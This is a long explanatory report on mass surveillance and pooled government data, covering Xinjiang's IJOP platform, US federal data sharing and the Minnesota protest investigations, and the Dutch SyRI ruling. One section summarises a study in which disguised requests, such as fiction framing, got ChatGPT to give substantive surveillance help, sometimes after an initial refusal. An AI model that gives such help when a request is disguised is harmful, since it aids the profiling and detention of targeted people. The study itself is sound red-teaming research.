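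The bulletin also reports that when officials checked the names, they found that some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some documents belonged to dead people whose identities others were using. The party committee called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to track them down, whereas an analyst in an ordinary office would have treated such a mismatch as a reason to doubt the flag. It also told officials to respond more severely when several members of a "gang" had warning tags, so a person's associates could count against her again. Public officials could resolve a flag more easily. If a check found no breach of the rules, they could settle the matter with their employer and sign a guarantee.

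Two other bulletins from the same month show how little evidence a detention needed. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) concerned 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. The authorities believed that 75 of them were in China, including 23 Australians. Officials had to check each person, and if someone had not yet given up Chinese citizenship and officials could not rule out terrorism, they were to put that person in "concentrated education and training" first and examine them there.

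The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) listed 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same ID card. Officials had to report any detentions within three days. It is very hard to prove in that time that a stranger is not a terrorist, and under these rules any doubt counted against the person.

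### The reasons on the Aksu list

Unlike the bulletins, which give totals, a second leak explains in a sentence or two why officials detained each person. It is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four southern prefectures. An anonymous source supplied it in late 2018 to Radio Free Asia, which passed it to Human Rights Watch in 2020. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Human Rights Watch also found 14 of the spreadsheet's 27 Chinese phone numbers on the messaging service WeChat, and most of the accounts had photographs, names and locations that pointed to Uyghurs from Aksu. These checks cover a small part of the list, but together with its official wording they make a forgery unlikely.

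The platform had flagged most of the people for their relationships or communications, or for travelling or staying with someone under suspicion. It flagged one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Her entry gives their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered and said the police had interrogated Ms. T about her. She said she had since heard that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

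Some of the alleged offences were decades old. Officials detained one man because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and had let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained a woman who had gone to Kashgar once and spent one night in Hotan, both in 2013. Other reasons for detention included switching off a phone repeatedly, failing to pay rent on land and being "born after the 1980s".

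About 10% of the people, or just over 200, were on the list for "terrorism" or "extremism". Their entries contain no allegations of committed or planned violence. About a fifth of this group had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest, more than 160 people, were relatives of someone who had done so or of someone in detention for terrorism or extremism. The list does not describe the material, so a few of the files may have been dangerous, but that would not explain why the relatives were detained.

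### When the flagged conduct is lawful

Ms. T was a false positive if the platform was meant to find terrorists, but not if it was meant to find people with contacts abroad.

For the first target, the bulletin's figures give a precision of roughly 2.9% (706 of 24,412 flags), if criminal detention marks a confirmed threat. That figure is too high, because Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that an "abnormal" beard can be an offence. PRODIGAL's main detector had similarly low precision, but an analyst there could have closed the innocent cases. Officials in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 of the remaining 23,706 people to camps, so they evidently did not regard most of these flags as mistakes.

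Better accuracy would have helped a few people. One person on the Aksu list had lost an ID card that someone else then used, and a better identity check might have prevented the detention. It would not have helped Ms. T, because her record was accurate.

For others, a more accurate system would have made things worse. A young woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that the police phoned her mother and accused her of lying about how long she had used her phone number. Frightened, her mother got a new SIM card with her son's ID. Two days later the authorities detained the mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin. A system that was worse at matching phones to people might have missed them.

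The IJOP differs from Chicago's list, which began with a worthwhile aim and was then repurposed. The IJOP's main fault is what it targets, so the remedy has to be a limit on what the state may look for and a court that can enforce it. Human Rights Watch accordingly asks China to shut the platform down and delete the data, rather than lower the error rate.

Many of the triggers were legal under Chinese law, although a defender could argue that every state decides which conduct is suspicious, and that some of the conduct on the Aksu list, such as marrying under age, was illegal. Human Rights Watch points out that no Chinese law bans WhatsApp or limits how long people may stay abroad. China's constitution also requires a prosecutor or a court to approve every arrest. The use of the platform therefore seems to break China's own rules, although a new law that permitted all this would not make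 Ms. T's detention any fairer.

### The government's account

The Chinese government says that it is fighting separatism, terrorism and extremism, and that its technology targets criminals "with precision". It can cite real violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Ürümqi, the regional capital. It claimed in a March 2019 white paper to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The government describes the camps as vocational training centres that combat terrorism, according to an AFP report in the Oudtshoorn Courant (2020).

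The leaked documents do not support the claim of precision. In one week, four prefectures sent more people to the camps than the government says it arrested as terrorists in the whole region in about five years. The app has officers look for violent videos and for families of suicide bombers, which fits the official aim, but those are a small part of what it collects. Human Rights Watch concludes that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. It inferred this from the app, since no outsider has examined the central software.

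The claim about vocational training is also weak. Bulletin 14 lists "education and training" among the measures for dealing with suspects, between criminal detention and interrogation. The Aksu list describes three levels of strictness in the camps and suggests that people who talked back went to stricter areas. Ms. T was already training for a different career when the police detained her. Some inmates may have learned a trade, but officials chose them because they were under suspicion.

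### Who else used the data

The platform exchanged records with other agencies. The Intercept (2021) obtained a police database from Ürümqi that holds millions of text messages, phone contacts and call records, along with banking and shopping records. It also contains evidence that police received biometric data from medical check-ups under a public health programme, "Physicals for All".

In 2018 and 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, officials were using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model party members. In Turpan they used it to pick politically reliable people for "labour transfers", which could be hard to refuse and send Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China under close and often coercive supervision. CETC also built a platform with the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim population.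 A procurement document from January 2020 lists the price as nearly $43 million, but it is unclear how the police there use the platform.

### The platform since 2023

The bulletins date from 2017 and the Aksu list from late 2018, so they can't show how many people the platform flags today. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that mass surveillance and arbitrary detention continue. Some camps appear to have closed, but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the abuses "may constitute" crimes against humanity. Beijing dismissed the finding, and the office has published no substantive update on its monitoring since.

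More recent evidence comes mostly from what the authorities buy. In *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026), an analyst at the Washington research group C4ADS, searched about 420,000 government-approved projects in the region for data centres. She describes the IJOP as still in operation, but her new evidence concerns the equipment around it. For example, a vocational school in Yanqi signed a contract in October 2024 for a system with 15 facial-recognition devices that sends staff an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. The contract doesn't show that these alerts reach the IJOP, and Kondi warns against generalising from her cases. She also writes that the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards forced labour, which fits the use of the platform's data in Turpan.

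Her second study, *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026), finds that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and are acquiring AI-based biometric tools. It draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Such records are good evidence of what the police ordered, but they can't show how many people a system flagged or what happened to them.

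Foreign companies supplied some of the technology. The school's contract specified American processors and graphics cards, none of them powerful enough to fall under US export controls. An Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), traces systems elsewhere in China to ordinary sales by US firms.

### Language models as assistants

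In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a ChatGPT user who was probably connected to a Chinese government entity and wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model" (*PRC-linked abuse*, 2025). The tool would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when people in this category travelled. The proposal never defined "high-risk", so an accurate match would show only that the traveller was on a police list.

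The user asked for a proposal, not working software, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used the tool. The company described the activity as individual use rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The published cases don't show how common such requests are, because OpenAI selected them and presented them as part of an argument for "democratic AI".

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Nicholas Vincent (2026) tested how the chatbot responds to such requests. Between March and May 2026, they entered 110 requests in the free public version, on tasks from camera networks to profiling individuals. Half were in plain language, and half used known tricks for getting round its safeguards, such as presenting the task as fiction. The researchers read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

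ChatGPT gave such help for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, or 73 of 110 in total. A few answers began with a refusal and then supplied part of what the user wanted. As a check, two other language models were used to judge the same answers, and their judgments matched the researchers' in at least 84% of cases.

The two-thirds figure applies only to these requests, which the researchers refined through trial runs and did not intend as a representative sample. The plain and disguised requests also described different tasks, so the gap between 33 and 40 does not prove that the disguises worked. Some requests could have come from an engineer with an ordinary job, since airports use large camera networks as well as police states. Rejecting every such request would therefore turn away many legitimate users, but a chatbot that accepts them usually can't find out who will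 be on the watch list.

A state with contractors like CETC has little need for a chatbot's help. That help would matter more to a small police bureau, a school or a company without its own engineers. They would still need the data, which in Xinjiang came from compulsory ID checks, phone searches and home visits by 200,000 officials.

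## Pooling data across US federal agencies in 2025 and 2026

US tax, benefit, immigration and police agencies hold most residents' addresses, incomes and family ties. For decades they kept these records mainly in separate systems, each with its own rules, but the Trump administration has been joining the records since March 2025. American officials do not go from house to house recording people's religion and blood type, as officials in Xinjiang did, and the existing records give them less need to.

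### The case for sharing

In January 2000 the CIA learned that the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa. In March it learned that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on its watch list until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies had to replace a "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one. But the CIA already had the right names, so the case supports passing on warnings quickly and offers little evidence on whether to combine everyone's records.

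Detecting fraud is a better reason to match whole databases. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Agencies often can't detect fraud from their own files. The Treasury doesn't know who has died, for example, but the Social Security Administration usually does. In a five-month trial using Social Security's full list of deaths, the Treasury prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments.

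On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". It required agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and to remove internal guidance that hindered sharing. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data held by contractors. The order's stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse. It has to operate within existing law, but it set no limit on later uses of the combined records, and the largest transfers were soon used for immigration enforcement instead.

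### What the agencies have joined

The table gives four of the main transfers and the first significant rulings on them. Most of these rulings were preliminary.

| Records | Transfer | Early rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 addresses in August 2025 | A judge in Washington blocked further transfers in November 2025; in a separate case, an appeals court refused in February 2026 to block the underlying agreement |
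| Medicaid enrolment | A July 2025 agreement gave ICE access to data on 79 million people | A judge in San Francisco let ICE have basic details such as addresses, but not health records, from the states that sued |
| Food stamps | The Agriculture Department demanded recipients' data from the states | A judge blocked the demand in October 2025 for the states that sued |
| Social Security | Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, sought access to personal records | The Supreme Court allowed access in June 2025 while the case continued |

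The central issue in the tax case was a safeguard against false matches. The law lets an agency ask for a taxpayer's address in a criminal investigation only if it supplies an address it already has for that person, so that the IRS can check that both agencies mean the same person. Many of ICE's requests had no usable address. If the name was common, the IRS could easily have directed officers to the wrong person's home.

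Homeland Security rebuilt SAVE, a system for checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits, so that states could compare whole voter rolls with Social Security's citizenship data. Texas used it to check more than 18 million voters and in October 2025 reported 2,724 "potential noncitizens". Travis County officials found that about a quarter of the county's flagged voters had shown proof of citizenship when they registered. Social Security's data is often out of date because people who become citizens don't always tell the agency.

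Paro (2026) reports in *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about government data, that on 9 October 2026 a court barred the Justice Department from running state voter rolls through federal databases. The department asked the court to let it continue. Later that month, voting and privacy groups sued to make Homeland Security delete voter records from at least 47 states.

The software company Palantir supplies ICE's main tools for searching and linking such data, including the agency's case management system. Another tool, ELITE, shows possible deportation targets on a map and opens a file on each. It also gives a "confidence score", which the news site 404 Media found described in a user guide in January 2026. The score rates how likely the person is to live at the address shown, not how dangerous they are.

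A score for an address can still lead to the arrest of people who were never on the list. IBTimes UK describes an operation in Oregon in October 2025, after ELITE had flagged a neighbourhood. Officers stopped a van, smashed its window and pulled out a woman on her way to work. They scanned her face with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which returned two different names. They detained her anyway, along with about 35 other people that day.

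ICE plans to add more analysts. *ICE Planning $100 Million ‘Nightmare’ Domestic Spy Program* (2026), which Portside reprinted from The American Prospect, describes procurement documents for ERO ONE, a programme that would place 142 intelligence contractors with top secret clearances in more than two dozen cities.

### NSPM-7 and the Joint Mission Center

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It orders a national strategy against domestic terrorism and organised political violence, and directs investigators to pursue the networks and funding sources behind violent conspiracies as well as the people who take part. It also instructs the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence.

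NSPM-7 lists beliefs it associates with such violence, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* describes these beliefs as indicators of domestic terrorism. NSPM-7 itself calls them "common threads" in violent conduct, so its defenders can argue that it describes motives, which detectives have always examined, and does not make any opinion a crime.

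However, the list is almost useless for finding unknown suspects. Suppose 500 of America's roughly 260 million adults are planning political violence, and all 500 are among the 50 million adults who hold one of the listed views. Then one in 100,000 people with such a view is a threat, a lift of about 5 over the rate among all adults. Investigators who started from beliefs would have to clear 49,999,500 innocent people.

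The FBI runs an NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center to carry out the strategy. Ten agencies take part in the centre, whose stated aim is to "proactively identify networks". Talking Points Memo published records that the watchdog group American Oversight obtained under the freedom of information law. They include organisation charts from May 2026 and a list of ten IRS agents and three IRS analysts on loan to the centre. Two lawyers from the deputy attorney general's office also belong to the centre. Emails between IRS employees, including one who works in the division that handles tax-exempt groups, mention a "Violent Anarchist Task Force" working group.

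IRS staff are useful in such a centre because they know how to trace money, such as a group's payments for explosives. Their presence makes it much easier to exchange names and leads, but the FBI still normally needs a court order to see tax returns in a non-tax investigation. The released pages are heavily redacted and do not show what software the centre uses, whether it scores anyone, or how many people it has looked at.

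The Justice Department declined to comment on the records, but it has strongly denied in the past that its work under NSPM-7 infringes freedom of speech. The FBI says it investigates violence, not protected speech or peaceful protest. Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) points to a weakness in the FBI's rule, which forbids investigations based "solely" on protected speech. An agent can satisfy the rule by adding one other reason, such as a tip or a shared contact.

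### Operation Puppet Master

The best evidence of how investigators draw links under NSPM-7 comes from a criminal case in Minneapolis. In the winter of 2025–26 the administration sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota, and large protests followed. On 24 January 2026 Border Patrol agents shot dead Alex Pretti, a nurse who was filming officers. Four days later Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's investigative branch, opened Operation Puppet Master. The operation's opening report described an organised network that supported "violent opportunists and agitators". A second investigation, Project Whipple Shield, followed two weeks later.

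In June prosecutors charged 15 people whom they linked to a group called Direct Action Minnesota, or DAMN. The charges include conspiracy to impede a federal officer, interstate stalking, threats and assaults. All 15 have pleaded not guilty. On 13 August Kevin Riach, the lawyer for one defendant, Isaac Sant, asked the court to order the release of more government records and attached dozens of HSI documents. Many details here come from his motion (Riach (2026), *Defendant's Motion for Discovery Under Rule 16 and Brady/Giglio*), which is an advocate's account but quotes the documents at length.

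One exhibit is a slide titled "The Conspiracy", which HSI prepared and prosecutors showed to the grand jury. It shows 18 organisations, including the AFL-CIO (the country's largest federation of unions), a state teachers' union, the local Democratic Socialists and a small bicycle repair shop called the Grease Pit. HSI agent Desmond Garcia told the grand jury that the slide was "just a snapshot" of other organisations that DAMN's members belonged to.

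In graph terms, each organisation is two hops from DAMN, through a person who belongs to both. Riach infers that the government treats any such organisation as part of the conspiracy. The AFL-CIO's unions have about 15 million members, and if one of them joined DAMN, all of them are within three hops of it. A link through something so large carries almost no information about the other people connected to it, as with the voicemail numbers in the NSA's phone records.

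For some of the 18 groups, the government has a link to something the group did, not only a shared member. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. investigated left-leaning groups during Minnesota immigration crackdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, notes that some groups ran group chats that tracked agents' vehicles, and that the indictment describes defendants relying on such chats. But tracking vehicles is not necessarily illegal, and the judge in the case had already ruled in another case that police cannot arrest protesters merely for following agents' cars.

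Investigators followed other links too:

- **Money.** HSI obtained years of bank transfers to and from the Service Employees International Union, in an inquiry into "domestic terrorist financing". It found union dues, strike payments, pensions and medical expenses.
- **Web links.** HSI ordered PayPal and Venmo to supply the payment records of Voices for Racial Justice, a training organisation. The only reasons on file were that its website carried articles against ICE and linked to three other groups.
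- **Presence.** Agents recorded number plates outside a meeting at a Lutheran church in Roseville. They looked up the owners, searched social media for photographs, and compiled addresses, jobs and family details for each attendee.

The operation was large for a case with 15 defendants. Portside's *ICE Is Running One of the Largest Anti-Left Surveillance Operations* (2026), reprinted from WIRED, counts about 120 HSI agents, 11 of them undercover. States Newsroom's *New court filings reveal more details of undercover agents’ surveillance* (2026) reports that agents also captured the contents of Signal group chats and that prosecutors have said they hold 20 terabytes of data. At one library meeting, an undercover agent heard members of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, discuss de-escalation and a police liaison. The agent reported that the group was focused on "peaceful" protests, according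 to ABC News' *Documents show federal surveillance operation in Minnesota targeted progressive groups, unions* (2026). HSI still obtained the group's financial records.

None of these documents shows automated scoring of people. As far as the filings show, HSI staff chose the 18 organisations, and agents decided whose number plates to look up. Software helped with individual steps. Clearview AI, which searches billions of online photographs for similar faces, suggested matches for Sant, and someone accepted them. According to Riach, they include photographs of a different man with his pregnant wife and young daughter. The case is therefore poor evidence about the accuracy of algorithms, but it illustrates what people may do with a graph when they have already decided that it shows a conspiracy.

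### The government's answer and the court

The government says it is prosecuting violence. According to the indictment, demonstrators threw blocks of ice at law enforcement vehicles in January and boxed in federal agents near their headquarters, and some defendants later put debris on a road to block it. When he announced the charges, Minnesota's US attorney, Daniel Rosen, promised that his office would distinguish lawful protest from crime. Garcia testified that HSI had a criminal reason for investigating every individual and that nobody was "even researched on for First Amendment protected activities".

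Investigators need some freedom to follow links that lead nowhere. If a group plans assaults, somebody may be paying for its equipment, and an agent can't know a union is innocent without looking. The opening report for Project Whipple Shield also included a promise to protect the rights of peaceful demonstrators. But Garcia's statement is very hard to reconcile with the church dossiers, unless HSI had evidence against everyone in the room. NOTUS's *The U.S. Surveilled Left-Leaning Groups During Immigration Crackdown in Minnesota* reports that the plans to investigate the groups' funding and structure were made before agents had identified any specific criminal basis. None of the organisations faced charges at the time of the August reports.

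Riach wants the remaining records to argue that the government selected his client because of his politics. At a hearing on 27 August, a prosecutor replied that the defence had not met the high threshold for such a request and that the charges rested only on criminal conduct, according to States Newsroom's *Attorney argues to force government to release more surveillance records* (2026). The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) from FIRE, the Society for the Rule of Law and Democracy, and the Cato Institute supports disclosure. The Society is a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, so support for disclosure doesn't come only from the left.

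The Dispute Index's *Minnesota 15* (2026) covers the case up to late October. In September the Justice Department argued that wider disclosure could endanger agents and other investigations. It also said that Operation Keyhole, which Riach suspected was a broader spying programme, was a source of funding and administrative support dating from 2008. The court held an evidentiary hearing on 20 October because the department had supported new factual claims only with its lawyers' arguments. The court then asked for more written submissions, and the department filed a revised indictment on 22 October. No judge had yet decided whether the surveillance was justified.

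### One wrong link in three systems

An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) described Elle, a Minneapolis resident who often observed ICE in her neighbourhood. She said officers had called her by her wife's name. The car she was driving was registered to her wife, so the officers had probably looked up the number plate and assumed the driver was the owner.

A mistake like this can spread. Suppose Ana borrows Chloe's car to attend a meeting at a church, while Chloe stays at home.

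| System | What it receives | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | A photograph of Chloe's number plate | Chloe attended the meeting |
| FBI | Chloe's name from Homeland Security | Chloe is an associate of the group |
| IRS | Chloe's name from the FBI | Chloe is of interest to two other agencies |

Suppose one person in 10,000 is involved in violence, and attending this meeting makes someone ten times more likely to be involved. An analyst who believes the first entry should put Chloe's chance at about one in 1,000. If he treats all three entries as independent evidence, he multiplies the odds by ten three times and gets about one in 11. But the three entries all rest on one photograph of a parked car, and Chloe's chance is still one in 10,000.

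If Chloe persuades Homeland Security to correct its record, the other two agencies still hold their copies. A label on each entry naming its original source would show the IRS analyst that all three came from the same photograph. A list of everyone who received the entry would let Homeland Security recall it. Neither is technically hard, but both depend on agencies keeping the labels when they copy the data.

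Errors have spread this way before. After the September 2001 attacks, Eric Garris, who ran the website Antiwar.com, received an email threatening to hack his site and forwarded it to the FBI. The FBI recorded this as a threat by Garris to hack the FBI's site. A 2004 memo assessing Antiwar.com repeated the mistake, which Garris learned of only years later from released documents.

Agencies can also share a flag when the record behind it is accurate. In January 2026 an ICE officer in Maine told an observer, Colleen Fagan, that she would go into a database of domestic terrorists. Homeland Security has repeatedly denied having such a database, and Mother Jones (2026) reports that the department's lawyer told a court that a search had found no data on her. In June OPB's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) quoted Fagan's lawyer, who argued that a letter from ICE to Congress proves the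 agency keeps official records on observers its agents accuse of interfering.

The Stochastic Parrot's *A Court Filing Says ICE Kept Dossiers on Its Watchers* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage, summarises a later WIRED story. A filing in the Maine case alleges that an agent entered observers' photographs and number plates in ICE's Palantir-built case system, with the label "Professional Protestor". The filing alleges that there were six such people, while the government counts eight. Homeland Security calls the lawsuit meritless. Its denial that it keeps a protester database may be literally true, but a case system that any agent can search serves the same purpose.

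Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that officers stopped two observers at the Canadian border because of an encounter with ICE months earlier. If so, a record of that encounter had reached officials who knew nothing about the incident itself.

### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after scandals over government files on protesters. Subsection (e)(7), which bears directly on the church dossiers, forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, including speech, religion and assembly. Agencies can exempt police files from much of the Act but not from this provision.

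The ban has an exception for records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity", and courts disagree about how long the exception lasts. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the FBI may keep a record that was relevant when it was collected. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019) the appeals court for the western states held that keeping a record needs its own justification, and ordered the FBI to delete the 2004 memo. Neither ruling binds courts in Minnesota. Under the 1996 ruling, a lawful investigation of DAMN might justify keeping the dossiers for decades, but under *Garris* HSI would have to show why it still needed them.

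Sharing has an even wider exception. An agency may disclose a record without the person's consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected it. The agency drafts this purpose limitation itself by writing a list of routine uses, which it publishes and opens to comment for 30 days. A court can find a use incompatible, but only if someone discovers the transfer and sues.

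The Act also does little to stop errors like Chloe's. An agency must make a reasonable effort to check that a record is accurate before sharing it, unless the recipient is another agency. The right to see and correct a file often doesn't apply to police systems. The Act covers only citizens and permanent residents.

Compensation is also hard to get. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Social Security Administration had given investigators the records of a pilot, Stanmore Cooper, in an operation that compared lists of pilots with benefit claims. The records revealed that he had HIV, which he had concealed from the Federal Aviation Administration. A lower court found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act. The Supreme Court held that he could recover damages only for financial loss and not for mental distress, which is the harm that most people on a secret list suffer.

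### Rules for matching, data mining and AI

Under the Computer Matching Act of 1988, agencies that compare databases to check benefits must sign a written agreement, and an internal board must approve it. Before they cut anyone's payments, they must verify the match independently, notify the person and allow time for a reply. However, the Act mostly concerns benefits and federal staff. It exempts matches by law enforcement agencies that are already investigating a specific person, and it does not require the FBI to verify a match before adding someone to a list of suspects.

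A 2007 law requires agencies to report to Congress every year on data mining, including how well it works. It defines data mining as searching for patterns that suggest terrorism or crime without starting from particular people or groups. SKYNET would fit this definition, but contact chaining and the Minnesota chart would not, because they start from a suspect. The law also exempts searches for fraud in government programmes, and finding such fraud was the stated purpose of the March 2025 order. Another exemption, for searches for threats to government computers, may cover much of the FBI's monitoring of its own staff. Agencies can therefore comply fully with the law without reporting on most of the systems described here.

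The White House budget office issued rules in April 2025 for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their effects, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal, or else stop using them. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and an agency can argue that a score was only one factor among several and so not a principal basis for the decision. The rules don't cover national security systems, or charts that analysts draw by hand, since those involve no AI.

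Agencies largely avoid the warrant requirement when they buy data. The Supreme Court's rulings on location records concern data that the government demands from a company. Agencies have maintained that they can buy similar records from data brokers without a warrant, as any advertiser can. The Supreme Court has not settled whether they are right. The Oversight Board has no quorum, so it cannot open a project to investigate counter-terrorism uses of such data.

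### Proposals for reform

The Privacy Act Modernization Act, which Democratic senators introduced in 2025, would narrow routine uses and make it easier to sue. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate didn't vote on it. Montana adopted a version of it for its own police in 2025. The Privacy Act bill would do more to limit pooling, because the other bill doesn't cover data the government already holds.

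State "firewall" bills would bar state agencies from passing records to federal agencies without a court order or some other strong legal reason. New York has had such a law for driver records since 2019. Its motor vehicle department may not give these records to immigration agencies without a judge's order, and must tell drivers when an agency asks for theirs. The Justice Department sued over the law in February 2025, and a federal judge dismissed the case that December.

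The federal objection to these laws has some merit, because an officer who can't look up a number plate may approach a car without knowing that its owner is wanted for murder. A firewall also protects only the records behind it, and a federal agent may be able to get the same details from a broker or an insurer's files. Still, a firewall on vehicle records could have made the Roseville dossiers much harder to compile, since the agents began with number plates. It also works before the records are transferred, whereas a lawsuit under the Privacy Act usually comes after copies have spread.

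None of these proposals would have prevented the union summonses. Riach argues that HSI broke an existing law, the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which usually requires the government to notify an account holder when it seeks bank records this way. HSI asked the institutions to keep its requests secret indefinitely. A quicker way to enforce the act might be a more useful reform here, though a court would first have to decide whether the act protects a union's accounts as well as an individual's.

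### What a supplier can refuse

Software companies can use contracts to prohibit uses of their products that the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to do this with the Pentagon, seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. On this view, a promise to obey the law is not enough to prevent mass surveillance.

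The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions beyond those in law. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. There is a reasonable democratic argument for that position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems.

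Courts have disagreed about whether designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's main designation, which was made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. FIRE, one of the groups that support disclosure in Minnesota, had filed a brief backing Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

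While it stands, a supplier that insists on limits risks losing much of its government business, and its competitors have good reason to accept any use the law allows. Even a successful contract term binds only one customer's use of one product. Such a term would probably have made little difference in Minnesota, where HSI needed only a list of memberships and a PowerPoint slide to connect a bicycle shop to a conspiracy.

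## European rulings on analysing pooled data

US agencies can share most records under a "routine use" that they draft themselves. European governments face a harder test, because courts can ask whether pooling and analysing people's records is proportionate to the aim, even when a parliament has approved it. Between 2020 and 2023, Dutch, EU and German courts applied this test to systems meant to identify fraudsters, terrorists and future offenders. All accepted that a state may search pooled records, but they set conditions the governments had not met.

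### SyRI and its secret risk model

The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "risk indication system") looked for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Dutch agencies had been linking records for this purpose for years before SyRI gained its own legal basis in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they checked the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against water consumption, presumably because high water use could suggest that someone who claimed to live alone did not.

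The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a project worked:

1. Two or more agencies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI, usually on one neighbourhood.
2. A foundation combined their records, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. Each warning sign, or indicator, earned points, and rarer ones earned more.
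3. If a person's or an address's total passed a cut-off, the foundation restored the names and sent the records to analysts at the labour inspectorate.
4. The analysts decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister issued a "risk report" on each, which could stay in a register for two years.

The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts, pensions, education and fines. Police and prosecutors could not supply data, but they could ask for the risk reports. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette but did not have to tell residents that SyRI had processed their records or issued a report about them.

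Giving more points to rarer signs is a simple form of anomaly detection, and it has the usual weakness that unusual behaviour can be innocent. One of the few published examples was a person who has several garages in a neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time. That person could be running an undeclared car business or sorting out his late father's car collection.

Privacy groups and a trade union federation argued that SyRI was a dragnet that used deep learning. The government replied that it only compared existing facts, using a simple decision tree, and did not predict anyone's behaviour. The court could not tell who was right, because the government refused to disclose the model or its indicators. The government feared that people would change their conduct to avoid being flagged.

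The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to private life that also protected the engineer in *Bărbulescu*. A state may interfere with this right only if the interference is necessary and fairly balanced against its aim. The court accepted much of the government's case, holding that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that risk profiles could be lawful. Uncontested estimates put welfare fraud alone at half a billion to one billion euros. The claimants said SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court did not require the government to prove in advance that the system worked.

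SyRI's secrecy was decisive because it prevented anyone from checking the other safeguards. A flagged person could hardly contest a score without knowing what had raised it. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court could not check whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, or whether a project needed so much data. The analysts' review did not solve this because their selection method was also secret. No independent body reviewed projects beforehand, and nobody assessed the need for the combined data because each agency considered only its own records.

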